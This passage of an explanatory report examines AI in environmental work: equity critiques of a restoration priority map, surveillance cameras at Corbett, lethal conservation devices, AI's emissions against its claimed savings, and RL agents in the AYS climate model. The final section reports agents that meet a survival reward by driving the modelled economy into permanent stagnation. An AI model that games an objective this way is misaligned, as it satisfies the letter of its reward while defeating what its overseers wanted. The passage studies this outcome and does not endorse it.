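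For each species, the researchers estimated the risk of extinction as

r = 1 − (present habitat ÷ original habitat)^0.25.

When a species' habitat grows from 10% to 20% of its original extent, its risk falls from 44% to 33%, but growth from 50% to 60% lowers the risk only from 16% to 12%. The formula therefore favours land that is important to species that have lost most of their habitat.

Restoring 15% of the converted land in the best places could prevent 60% of expected extinctions and absorb 299 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 30% of the increase in the atmosphere since the Industrial Revolution, although forests would take decades to absorb it. Choosing the cheapest land would achieve only 34% of the possible benefit for species and 39% for the climate. A plan that weighed species, climate and cost together achieved 91% of the benefit for species and 82% for the climate, and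 cost 27% less than one that considered only species and climate.

### The people on the priority land

Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people*, told policymakers not to use the map in its current form. Its objective counted carbon, species and money, but not the rights and well-being of the people who live on the land. The map marked most of the Indian state of Kerala as a priority. Kerala is home to 33 million people and is famous for farms that grow trees and crops together and are rich in carbon and wildlife. The model compared these farms with old-growth forest, which implies that restoring the land means removing the farmers.

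The measure of cost creates a less obvious problem. Strassburg and colleagues estimated 40 years of lost farm profits from crop and beef prices, then added the cost of restoration. Suppose two farms offer the same benefits and would each cost $2,000 a hectare to restore, but a well-equipped farm would lose $4,000 a hectare in profits and a poor one $1,000. The total costs are then $6,000 and $3,000 a hectare. Because the formula divides benefits by cost, the poor farm scores twice as high, even if its owners would lose most of their food. Fleischman and colleagues add that commodity prices miss much of what small farms grow for their own use, and that poor farmers often lack secure rights to their land.

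Schultz, Brockington and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps*, checked where the map's top priorities fall. About 85% of the top-priority squares are in the tropics. A global plan that followed the map to restore 15% of converted land would take very different shares of each country's farmland:

| Country | Share of farmland to restore |
|---|---|
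| Philippines | 96.7% |
| Nepal | 83.9% |
| Uganda | 34.1% |
| Brazil | 16.7% |
| United States | 0.1% |
| Germany | less than 0.1% |

Countries with more priority land tend to be poorer, more populous, more unequal and less secure in their food supply. The pattern is similar within tropical countries. In an average one, the squares that are darkest at night, a rough sign of less economic development, are about 15 percentage points more likely to be priorities than the brightest squares.

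Six of the critique's eight authors, including Fleischman, also worked on this study, so the study isn't an independent second opinion. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that night-time light is a poor measure of wealth among rural households. Much of the tilt towards the tropics arises because tropical land can hold so much carbon and so many species, but the poor would still bear most of the burden.

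Strassburg and colleagues had conceded part of this in the original paper. They said it left out social equity, cultural priorities and land tenure, and that local planners should deal with these and take account of the free, prior and informed preferences of Indigenous peoples and local communities. Fleischman and colleagues think local planning is too late a stage for this, because people then have to argue against a plan that powerful institutions have already accepted. They point to REDD+, an international scheme to reduce emissions from deforestation, where similar promises didn't prevent human-rights abuses. Defenders of global maps, whom Schultz and colleagues cite, respond that the maps put local decisions in a wider context and help countries coordinate.

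The optimiser could also have produced a more equal plan. Strassburg and colleagues tried making every country restore 15% of its own converted land, which cut the benefit for species by 28% and for the climate by 29%, and raised costs by 52%. They also tried raising farm yields first and restoring only the land that this freed in each country. The results were within 3% of the global plan, but Fleischman and colleagues object that more intensive farming also does harm. Neither version would stop a government from choosing its poorest farmers' land.

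Other scientists contested the map in the journal that had published it, but the farmers had no say in its criteria. Fleischman and colleagues warn of displacement but don't report that the map has displaced anyone. The same framework already supports restoration planning in Brazil, where one regional version counts poverty reduction through new jobs, so the method can include people's interests when someone asks for that.

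### Cameras and drones at Corbett

Stronger evidence of actual harm comes from the Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India. Social scientist Trishant Simlai spent 14 months there and interviewed 270 local people about the cameras and drones officials use to monitor wildlife. Simlai and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Gendered Forest* that these tools extend men's control over women into the forest and that people can easily use them for purposes other than conservation.

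Local women go to the forest for firewood and herbs, but many also go to escape violence and drinking at home. They sing together while they work, partly to keep elephants and tigers away. According to the University of Cambridge, where Simlai works, women who see a camera sing and talk more quietly because they don't know who is watching or listening. This makes a surprise encounter with a dangerous animal more likely. A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed, though nobody has shown that a camera played a part. Rangers also flew drones over women to frighten them out of the forest and stop them from gathering things they had a legal right to take.

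In 2017 a camera trap photographed an autistic woman relieving herself. Down To Earth's *Wildlife camera traps monitoring local women altering how they experience forest* reports that local men working as temporary forest staff circulated the picture and that people from her village set fire to camera traps.

They had few other ways to object. In Mongabay India's *Trishant Simlai on challenging the exploitative nature of conservation surveillance* (2025), Simlai says that the forest has no signs warning people about cameras, and that even the most junior staff can see the pictures. A woman from a marginalised community who complained would first have to explain what she was doing in the forest. Many people there also have more urgent problems, such as tigers and the loss of their land.

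The monitoring programme aimed to count animals, but its cameras also photographed people. Conservationists call these pictures "human bycatch", after the fishing term for animals caught unintentionally. The tiger count could be perfectly accurate even while the cameras were photographing people.

The forest department has alleged that Simlai broke the terms of his research permit. He replies that the permit covered a separate study of forest staff, and that he didn't need the department's permission to interview villagers outside the reserve. He also thinks the press exaggerated his findings, since some headlines suggested that the state had the cameras installed to spy on people.

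None of this needed AI. Software that recognises people could delete their pictures before any guard saw them, or it could alert a guard the moment a woman walked past. The forest department would choose between these uses, and the power argument is about who makes that choice. Simlai wants rules for the technology's use, not a ban. He describes how the Van Gujjars, herders whom officials have repeatedly evicted from forests, use drones, GPS and satellite images to map the land they are trying to reclaim. Very similar equipment helped to drive another group of people out of a forest.

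### Machines that kill for conservation

COTSbot is an underwater robot that hunts crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Roboticists at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built it with an arm that injects the starfish with a fatal dose of bile salts. QUT (2015) attributed an estimated 40% of the reef's total decline in coral cover to the starfish when it announced the robot's first sea trials.

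The robot has to tell spiky starfish from spiky coral. ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* reports that an early version of the detection software was about 65% accurate. At that stage, the robot was only meant to find starfish for human divers. Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* describes later trials in which researchers watched through the robot's cameras and approved every injection beforehand. Once the robot had proved reliable, they let it work alone and monitored the results. Its successor, RangerBot, also checks for coral bleaching and measures water quality, and QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* presents it as a tool for community groups as well as reef managers.

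COTSbot deals only with starfish and leaves out other causes of the reef's decline, such as climate change. Few people lose anything when it works, and those who dislike it can complain to the public authority that manages the reef. Chapman and colleagues mention the robot mainly to argue that such visible machines distract people from less visible but more influential software.

Mistakes by the Felixer, a device that kills feral cats in Australia, could do more harm. It stands beside a track, scans passing animals with lasers and sprays a poisonous gel onto any it identifies as a cat. The cat swallows the poison when it licks its fur. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* describes a trial in which twenty of the devices killed 33 cats in six weeks, about two-thirds of the cats in a large fenced paddock. They didn't fire at any of the 1,024 other things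 that passed, which included birds, lizards, small marsupials, vehicles and people.

If each pass were an independent test, that record would put the true error rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, though it may not hold in places with different animals. The guidance in *Feral cat management tool* warns that older units may endanger koalas, malleefowl (ground-nesting birds), small dogs and puppies, and says that newer units with AI cameras reduce this risk significantly. Operators need training and authorisation, and must first run each device in a photo-only mode. They may not load the poison if the device wrongly identifies more than 0.5% of other animals as targets.

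An average like this can hide a serious risk to a rare species. Suppose 1,000 kangaroos and 20 quolls (cat-sized native carnivores) walk past a device during its photo-only trial. If it mistakes five of the quolls for cats, its overall error rate is 0.49% and it passes, although it would poison a quarter of the quolls. Even identifying all 20 quolls correctly would prove little, because that result is consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. A separate error limit for each vulnerable species would be safer but would need much longer trials.

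People check the Felixer before it starts to kill, but nobody approves the individual shots. In *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, Pedler, Read and colleagues judged it safe for intensively managed conservation sites, though costly and prone to faults that took up staff time. Outsiders can inspect its photographs more easily than its software, because the algorithm is proprietary (Chambers, Wayne and colleagues, 2023, *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control*). The device's task also leaves out much that people care about, such as how much the cats suffer. Someone whose dog died could complain to the operator, but would struggle to find out why the device fired.

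### Planning anti-poaching patrols

Software can also direct people who use force. Chapman and colleagues list a 2019 program by Wang and others that plans patrols in protected areas and changes the route in response to new information about poachers. It treats the task as a game in which rangers and poachers respond to each other. Such a program succeeds when rangers catch poachers or stop them from killing animals, even if the person they catch was hunting to eat or the patrols frighten villagers away from land they are entitled to use.

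The records that such programs learn from can also be misleading. Suppose two valleys have equal amounts of poaching, but rangers have spent 80% of their time in one and 20% in the other. They will probably have found about 80 snares in the first valley for every 20 in the second. A planning program that treated these counts as a measure of poaching would keep sending most patrols to the first valley, and next year's counts would seem to confirm the choice. People there would face four times as many searches for the same amount of crime. Designers can correct for this by counting snares per hour of patrol, or by sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas, but only if they know about the problem.

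Openness is harder here than in the other cases because publishing tomorrow's patrol routes would help poachers avoid the rangers. Officials could still publish the objective, past routes and the number of people searched on them. Without those records, someone whom rangers keep stopping can't show that the plan is unfair. Chapman and colleagues give the program as an example of the technology and report nothing about its effects on people, so this is only a possible harm so far.

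### The same faults without AI

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that people did all this before AI. The tree-planting targets that threaten African savannas came from governments and their partners, rangers at Corbett flew the drones themselves, and officials have always set fishing quotas with some people's interests in mind. Chapman and colleagues largely agree, saying that those with power already decide whose version of the environment counts and that reinforcement learning passes some of this power to new people, mainly the developers.

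An explicit objective has an advantage over an official's private judgement because others can inspect it. Schultz and colleagues could calculate what the restoration map would mean for Nepal, and Fleischman and colleagues could trace the bias against poor farmers to how the formula measured cost. A committee that drew a similar map by discussion might have had the same bias, but there would have been no formula to check for the cause.

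This is a good argument for publishing objectives, but it doesn't cover all the cases. The Felixer's algorithm is a trade secret. A program trained by reinforcement learning can behave in ways that are hard to explain even when its reward is public. And being able to read an objective doesn't give people the power to change it, as in Kerala.

AI may also remove a check that older methods had. A government that wants to clear farmers from their land needs many officials and rangers to cooperate, and some may refuse or quietly do the job badly. Corbett shows that this check often fails, but a machine that does the officials' work removes it altogether. The power argument therefore gives a reason to expect more injustice of the existing kind wherever people can't challenge the objective, but it doesn't show that AI creates a new kind.

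The risk is easy to miss when a machine seems to be doing only a routine job. A program that sets fishing quotas is harder to classify than a robot that injects starfish, which performs a task, or a Green Leviathan, which would govern people. The program's developers may see setting quotas as a task, but for people who fish for a living it is a form of government.

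## Whether AI saves more emissions than it causes

Trials of contrail forecasts and cooling programs found real savings, but they covered only a couple of thousand flights and a few buildings. The case for using AI for environmental repair assumes that such savings could add up to more than AI's own emissions. Critics think estimates of AI's benefits are mostly guesses, while people have measured its harm. The analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, calls the evidence for massive climate benefits "weak" and the evidence of substantial harm "strong".

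The emissions AI saves are harder to measure than the emissions it causes. Anyone with a data centre's electricity bill and the emissions rate of its local grid can estimate the centre's emissions. A saving is the difference between actual emissions and what they would have been without AI, and that difference can't be measured directly. The emissions AI causes are therefore better documented than those it saves, but they aren't necessarily larger.

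### What data centres emit

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres' share was 1.7%. World demand rose by 3% in 2025, data-centre demand by 17%, and demand from centres that specialise in AI by 50%.

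The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of what the world emits by burning fuel. AI causes only part of this, because data centres also handle email, video streaming and banking. The agency expects around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. If AI spreads faster than expected, the figure could be 500 million tonnes, or 1.5% of all energy emissions, according to slides from the IEA (2025).

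People can make these numbers sound large or small. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) reports that the 400 largest data centres in the United States emit more in a year than Denmark. Sandle (2026), in *AI's climate cost may be smaller than we think*, reports on a University of Waterloo study and concludes that AI's share of total emissions may be far smaller than many commentators assume. Both can be right, because Denmark emits very roughly 40 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's total.

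A more serious disagreement is about which power stations' emissions to count. The simplest method multiplies a data centre's electricity use by the grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. But a new data centre adds demand, and the plants that meet it may be dirtier or cleaner than average. Data centres will need about 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. If new gas plants supplied all of it, at about 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, annual emissions would rise by 186 million tonnes. Coal, at about 950 grams, would add about 440 million tonnes, and new wind and solar farms would add very little.

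Joshi gives reasons to expect the dirtier outcome. Utilities in the United States cite demand from data centres when they keep coal plants open, and some technology companies are building their own gas plants. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Joshi also quotes a Bloomberg New Energy Finance estimate that data centres will raise the power sector's emissions by 10% over the coming decade. Ten percent of the sector's 2023 emissions is about 1.5 billion tonnes a year, more than four times the IEA's 350 million. The choice between average and added emissions may explain some of that gap, though probably not all.

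The electricity figures also omit the emissions from making chips, concrete and steel. Joshi adds that data centres compete with homes, cars and factories for batteries, turbines and grid capacity, which could slow the switch away from fossil fuels elsewhere. The extra emissions would be counted under other sectors.

### Helping to find more oil

Some of AI's emissions may come from how people use it. Joshi notes that fossil fuel companies use AI to streamline exploration and extract more. Counting only a data centre's electricity use leaves out the fuel that its customers then sell.

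The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, and burning a barrel releases a little over 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so oil emits roughly 15 billion tonnes a year. If AI raised oil use by 1%, it would add about 150 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as all data centres emit now. Raising oil production by 1% would add less, because the extra oil would lower the price and drive some other producers out of the market. If half of the new oil replaced oil that others would have sold, the increase would be about 75 million tonnes.

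AI can also cut the industry's emissions. According to the IEA, it helps companies find methane leaks from satellite data and repair them sooner. If the same company uses AI for both purposes, an estimate that counts only the emissions avoided by repairing leaks will overstate how much AI saves.

### The largest estimate of savings

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for a net saving. They estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in three sectors that together cause nearly half of the world's emissions. Nicholas Stern is an economist at the London School of Economics, and several of his co-authors work for the consultancy Systemiq.

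The researchers first rate each low-carbon product on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility. Each rating runs from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2), which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. They use a weighted sum to turn each combination into a single maturity score. They then match the scores to an S-shaped curve based on how similar technologies spread in the past, which was slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market filled up. Next, they judge what the ratings will be in 2035 with and without AI, and read the difference in adoption off the curve. For power and cars, they also estimate how much more use people would get out of the same equipment.

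| Sector | What AI changes by 2035 | Yearly saving (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind farms produce up to 20% more from the same capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins take 18–50% of the market instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | People share more trips, and electric cars' share is 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |

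These are potentials, not forecasts, and some would be hard to reach. Meat and dairy account for more than half of the top estimate. To reach it, AI would have to help find proteins that taste good enough and cut costs until every substitute is as cheap as the food it replaces, and people would have to want to eat them. The power figure also seems optimistic, because software can raise solar output only by wasting less power and running the equipment better, and most grids waste well under 20% of their solar power.

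The baseline assumes that governments keep their announced climate pledges. This is cautious in one way, because it leaves less pollution for AI to remove. But it may also assume much of the political will needed for AI's cleaner products to spread.

Stern and colleagues make two assumptions that raise their estimate of AI's emissions. They count the emissions of all data centres, which they put at 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes in 2035, and they assume that data centres run on average grid power, so companies get no credit for the renewable electricity they buy. Even so, the potential savings are well above the emissions. With the lowest emissions and the highest potential savings, the world would need to achieve only 7% of those savings to offset the emissions. With the highest emissions, 1.6 billion tonnes, and the lowest potential savings, 3.2 billion tonnes, it would need to achieve 50%.

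But they don't count rebound effects, AI's influence on economic growth, or its use in polluting industries such as oil. They acknowledge all this and say their purpose was to measure the possible reduction. They also leave out savings in other sectors, so the total potential could be larger. Still, their conclusion that AI's savings would "more than offset" its emissions holds only if the missing effects are small or cancel each other out.

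### A smaller estimate from existing tools

The IEA considers only AI tools that already exist, and estimates that their wide adoption would cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. The tools include software that chooses better routes and driving styles, which can make transport 5–10% more efficient, and better control of heating and cooling, which can save around 10% in buildings that have management systems. A better fuel mix can make cement production over 2% more efficient.

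This estimate is less than half of Stern's lowest figure, partly because it leaves out farming and any breakthroughs AI may bring. It is roughly 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The article quotes the agency's view that such cuts would be far larger than data centres' emissions but "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

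These savings are also only potential. The IEA says that nothing currently ensures widespread adoption, and that without the right conditions the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Lack of data is another. AI can't improve a boiler's operation without sensor data, and the IEA says that policies for sharing electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

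The agency's estimate seems more useful than Stern's for judging the near future because it extrapolates from case studies of tools that people have already tried. But the average building may save less than the ones in the case studies, because companies usually install such tools first where they expect the largest savings and are more likely to publicise the projects that worked.

A study for Google by Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, or 2.6–5.3 billion tonnes. A Microsoft study with the accountancy firm PwC put the figure at 1.5–4%. Stern and colleagues object that companies selling AI carried out both studies, and that neither was peer-reviewed or disclosed its full method. The objection is fair, but outsiders can't easily check Stern's results either, because Systemiq holds the data and makes them available only on request.

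### An audit of the claims

Joshi collected what he considered the most prominent claims that AI benefits the climate, and recorded what type of AI each one concerned and what evidence it cited. The 154 claims came from companies such as Google and Microsoft and institutions such as the IEA, according to CAAD's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate*.

Only 26% of the claims (about 40) cited published academic research, and 36% (about 55) cited no evidence. The rest relied on corporate reports, news articles, campaign group publications or unpublished academic work (Euronews, 2026). The 5–10% figure spread despite weak evidence. Particle.news' *New Report Calls Big Tech's AI Climate Claims Greenwashing* says Joshi traced it to a 2021 BCG blog post and a Google-commissioned report that drew on the consultants' own experience.

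Six environmental groups commissioned and published the audit: Beyond Fossil Fuels, Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition, the Green Web Foundation and Stand.earth. They have an interest in its result, just as Google has an interest in BCG's. Bias is probably a smaller problem here, because counting citations requires less judgement than forecasting the market for vegetarian cheese. But Joshi chose prominent claims rather than a random sample, so the percentages describe the public debate, not all research on AI and the climate.

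The audit shows that companies often haven't supported their claims, but those claims may still be true, so the audit can't show how much AI will save in emissions. Citing published research doesn't make a claim reliable either. Stern's estimate counts as published research, although much of it depends on the researchers' opinion of how attractive AI will make certain products.

Joshi's other finding is probably more important. Most of the claimed benefits come from what he calls traditional AI, meaning programs that do one narrow task, such as classifying images, while most of the growth in electricity use comes from generative AI, which produces text, pictures and video. He found no case in which consumer generative tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. DeSmog's *Big Tech Accused of AI 'Greenwashing'* also reports his complaint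 that technology companies fail to distinguish between the two kinds of AI.

Sasha Luccioni, who leads AI and climate work at the AI company Hugging Face, took no part in the audit but thinks it adds nuance. She says in e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing* that when people talk about AI that is bad for the planet, they mostly mean generative AI, and that the "good" kind is often predictive or "old-school".

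If this is right, comparing all the emissions AI saves with all the emissions it causes is the wrong basis for most decisions. Suppose a company wants permission for a data centre that will run chatbots, and points out that AI saves energy in cooling plants. The cooling program would still exist if the city refused permission, so its savings are no reason to approve the data centre.

The best reply is that the two kinds of AI overlap. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, have also improved predictions of how materials behave. The Claude agents that helped find a new enzyme system in September 2026 belong to the same family as consumer chatbots. If such agents discovered a much cheaper battery, generative AI would deserve some of the credit. This is plausible, and the effect on emissions could outweigh all the others considered here. But a possible future discovery is not a present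 saving, and scientific work would still justify only the computing that scientists use.

### When a saving makes people use more

If AI makes an activity cheaper or easier, people may do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels. A 30% rebound leaves 70% of the expected saving, and a rebound above 100% means that emissions rise.

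Driverless cars are the clearest example of how AI can both reduce and increase emissions. Pérez-Ortiz cites a 2023 study by Onat and colleagues in which self-driving cars had 21% lower operating emissions on average because they drive more efficiently. But people who can read or sleep in the car mind long journeys less, so they may move further from work or stop taking the train. The cars also drive around empty between passengers. Pérez-Ortiz cites a range of 2–47% more driving per household from other research.

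The total change in operating emissions is (1 − 0.21) × (1 + extra driving), which gives the following results:

| Extra driving | Operating emissions | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% lower | 8% |
| 10% | 13% lower | 38% |
| 27% | about the same | 100% |
| 47% | 16% higher | 177% |

The published estimates therefore range from a net cut in emissions to a net rise, with break-even at about 27% more driving. This calculation is only a guide, because it combines figures from separate studies and assumes that each extra mile produces the same emissions as the others.

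It also leaves out emissions from making the cars and building the infrastructure they need. When Onat and colleagues counted these and increased use, self-driving electric cars emitted about 8% more over their lifetime than electric cars with human drivers. Cleaner electricity wouldn't necessarily reverse this. It would reduce emissions from driving, so a 21% saving on driving would avoid fewer tonnes, while emissions from building the car may fall much more slowly.

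A company whose cars emit 21% less per mile can truthfully report progress while its total emissions grow. Even when counted accurately, emissions per mile has the same fault as any other proxy, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions.

AI's own energy use shows a similar pattern. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, and a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. If every ordinary web search became a simple AI query, those queries would use less than 1% of the electricity data centres consume. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If energy per task fell to a tenth and total use rose by half, people must have asked for fifteen times as much work. Much of the demand comes from new uses such as video, long chains of reasoning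 and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Some of that growth would have happened without the efficiency gains, so not all of it is rebound.

The largest rebound may be indirect. If AI makes people more productive, they will earn more and spend some of the money on flights, bigger homes and other things that use energy. MIT Sloan reports that Sterman and Turliuk found that even a modest boost to economic growth could raise projected warming far more than AI's own emissions do. The IEA estimates that growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, or 6–19 exajoules. By comparison, existing AI tools could save 13.5 exajoules if everyone adopted them.

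Richer people can also afford heat pumps and electric cars. In many rich countries, energy use has fallen while incomes have risen. Growth tends to raise energy use more in poorer countries, but it also brings people food, health care and electricity. Someone who counts only the added energy use leaves human welfare out of the objective.

### A worked balance

The IEA declines to add up its figures for data centres, savings and growth because some are much more certain than others. A rough sum is still useful for showing which assumptions matter. For 2035, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

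net saving = 1,400 × a × (1 − b) − d − g

Here a is the share of the IEA's estimated potential savings that people achieve, b is the rebound, d is the emissions from data centres and g is the emissions from extra growth. A 1% rise in energy demand adds about 350 million tonnes of emissions if the extra energy emits as much per unit as today's.

| Share achieved (a) | Rebound (b) | Data centres (d) | Growth (g) | Result |
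|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 350 | 0 | 1,050 saved |
| 50% | 0 | 350 | 0 | 350 saved |
| 50% | 30% | 350 | 0 | 140 saved |
| 50% | 30% | 500 | 0 | 10 added |
| 50% | 30% | 350 | 350 | 210 added |
| 100% | 0 | 350 | 1,050 | no change |

Without rebound or extra growth, achieving a quarter of the potential savings would cancel the expected emissions from data centres. That seems within reach, and it is the strongest part of the supporters' case. With a 30% rebound, the share needed rises to 36%. Extra growth matters more than rebound or data centres, because a 3% rise in energy demand would cancel all the remaining savings even if every company and household adopted the tools.

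The table overstates AI's emissions by including all data centres. If AI is responsible for half of their emissions, d falls from 500 to 250 in the fourth row, and the result changes from 10 added to 240 saved. However, the table also leaves out emissions from chip-making and extra oil, which makes the result too favourable to AI. It also combines the savings from every kind of AI. A similar calculation for generative AI alone would include most of the growth in electricity use but, on Joshi's evidence, almost no verified savings.

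Comparing emissions and savings in a single year also hides the effect of timing. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and data centres are emitting it now. Suppose their emissions rise steadily from 180 to 350 million tonnes a year over ten years, for a total of about 2,650 million tonnes. If savings grow steadily from zero to 700 million tonnes a year over the same decade, they total 3,500 million tonnes, more than the emissions. If adoption starts five years late and still reaches 700 million tonnes a year by the end, savings total only 1,750 million tonnes. AI would then save twice as much as it emitted in the final year, but its emissions over the whole decade would still exceed its savings by 900 million tonnes.

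On present evidence, AI's direct emissions are a small but fast-growing share of total emissions, and existing AI tools could offset them if widely used. Whether AI as a whole lowers emissions is unknown, because that depends mostly on adoption, rebound effects and growth, which are the hardest factors to estimate.

### What would settle it

Better measurement could narrow the range a good deal. Companies could test individual tools by switching the software on and off at random and comparing the energy bills, as researchers have done with cooling plants. They would need to do this in ordinary buildings as well as promising ones, and publish the failures.

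Measuring the rebound requires totals for whole cities or industries. Driverless taxis reach some cities years before others, so researchers could compare changes in total miles driven, train journeys and fuel sales between the early cities and similar late ones. If total transport emissions fell faster in the early cities, the efficiency gains would have outweighed the emissions from extra travel. The comparison would have to run for several years, because people take time to move house in response to a new taxi service.

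The most useful step towards measuring the emissions AI causes would be for technology companies to report how much electricity they use for generative AI, other AI and everything else, by place and by hour. Researchers could then work out which power stations increased their output to meet the demand. The IEA also wants more systematic disclosure of energy use. Oil companies could report how much of their new production they attribute to AI, although they have little reason to do so.

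No experiment can measure the effect on growth, because there is no second world economy without AI to compare with. Researchers will have to keep estimating it with models, and the results will depend heavily on climate policy. If a government sets and enforces a firm cap on emissions from power stations, a new data centre raises the price of pollution permits but can't raise total emissions from them. A cooling program that saves electricity can't lower that total either, unless the government tightens the cap, because someone else can buy the permits it frees.

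## How the choice of objective changes what climate-policy agents do

Researchers have trained AI programs to set climate policy in simulated worlds, though no government lets an AI set its real policy. They can change a program's objective, keep everything else the same and see what the program does differently. Several teams have used the same small simulation, called AYS, which Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2017) set out in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*. AYS was the smaller of the two worlds in which Strnad and colleagues trained their program, and it is simple enough to describe in full.

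### A world made of three numbers

AYS takes its name from its three variables. A is the excess carbon in the air, in gigatonnes above the pre-industrial level. Y is the world's economic output in dollars a year. S is accumulated knowledge of renewable energy, which stands for the energy that renewables have produced so far. Each has one equation:

dA/dt = E − A ÷ 50

dY/dt = (0.03 − 0.0000857 × A) × Y

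dS/dt = R − S ÷ 50

Fossil-fuel emissions, E, add carbon to the atmosphere, while oceans, plants and soils absorb 2% of the excess each year. Output would grow by 3% a year in an undamaged climate, but each gigatonne of excess carbon slightly lowers that rate. Knowledge grows with the renewable energy people produce each year, R, and people forget 2% of what they know each year.

The economy needs energy in proportion to its output. Renewables supply whatever fossil fuels don't, and the fossil share is

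1 ÷ (1 + (S ÷ σ)²).

Here σ, about 4 trillion gigajoules, is the level of knowledge at which renewable energy and fossil fuels cost the same. Well below that level, people burn mostly fossil fuels, learn little about renewables, and so go on burning fossil fuels.

Without any new policy, the modelled world moves towards one of two end states. In the green state, renewables have become so cheap that fossil fuels disappear, excess carbon falls to zero, and output and knowledge grow forever. In the black state, nobody uses renewables, excess carbon settles at 350 gigatonnes, and climate damage cancels economic growth, so output stays at about $48 trillion a year. The black state slightly exceeds the model's carbon limit of 345 gigatonnes but stays above its economic floor of $40 trillion.

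The starting point roughly matches the world of 2015, with 240 gigatonnes of excess carbon, output of $70 trillion and half a trillion gigajoules of knowledge. (The appendix by Strnad and colleagues lists 840 gigatonnes, apparently the total in the air, including the 600 that were there before industry.) Each year the program picks one of four actions. It can do nothing, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels through taxes or subsidies, halve the basic growth rate, or do both. Putting the starting values into the equations gives these rates of change in the first year:

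| Action | Output | Renewable knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.9% | −0.5% |
| Cheaper renewables | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| Slower growth | −0.6% | −0.5% |
| Both | −0.6% | +0.9% |

Excess carbon rises by about five gigatonnes in the first year whatever the program does, so its early choices mainly affect later years. If it does nothing, people forget about renewables faster than they learn about them, and the world crosses the carbon limit after about 22 years.

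### Two readings of "stay within the limits"

Strnad and colleagues' agents always reached the green state under the distance rule, which rewarded them for staying far from both limits. Under the survival rule, which gave them a point for each step inside both limits, they sometimes ended up with a fossil-fuelled economy.

Under the equations, a basic growth rate of 3% leads to the black state, which has slightly too much carbon, and a rate of 1.5% leads to one with too little output. At any rate between about 2.5% and 2.95%, the world settles within both limits. The program can't set such a rate directly, but it gets the same effect by slowing growth in roughly one year out of five. At an average of 2.7%, excess carbon settles at 315 gigatonnes and output settles at $44 trillion, more than a third below its starting level. If the program stops intervening, the world drifts over the carbon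 limit, and by then taxes and subsidies are too weak to bring renewables back.

The survival rule gives this stagnant world the same total score as the green one. The program's discount factor was 0.96, so one point every year forever adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.96) = 25 points in either world. A program that leads to stagnation can therefore be fully meeting its objective, although hardly anyone who asked for sustainability would be content with the result.

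The future the program reached depended on timing. It had to use both policies at first, because neither alone kept the world within the limits permanently. It then had to stop slowing growth before output fell below its lower limit. The world then moved towards the green state if people had learned enough about renewables by that point, and towards permanent fossil fuel use if they hadn't.

The trained program also found a plan its makers hadn't expected, which reached the green state without crossing either limit. Kittel and colleagues had concluded, using a method that divides the model's possible states into a grid, that the world had to either stay inside the limits and need management forever or cross the carbon limit for a while on the way to the green state. The new plan was welcome, but the same kind of search could also produce unexpected plans that do harm.

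### Paying for distance, thrift or arrival

Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared three rewards in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* The first rewarded distance from the limits, as Strnad and colleagues' did. The second used the same score but cut it by half in any year when the agent used one policy and by three-quarters when it used both, because real policies are costly and unpopular. The third and simplest gave +1 for reaching the green state, −1 for crossing a limit and nothing otherwise.

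For one family of learning methods, the choice of reward hardly changed what programs did in the first 50 years. They used both policies about three-quarters of the time and only made renewables cheaper the rest of the time. Programs penalized for each intervention behaved differently later, when they stopped intervening and let the economy reach the green state on its own.

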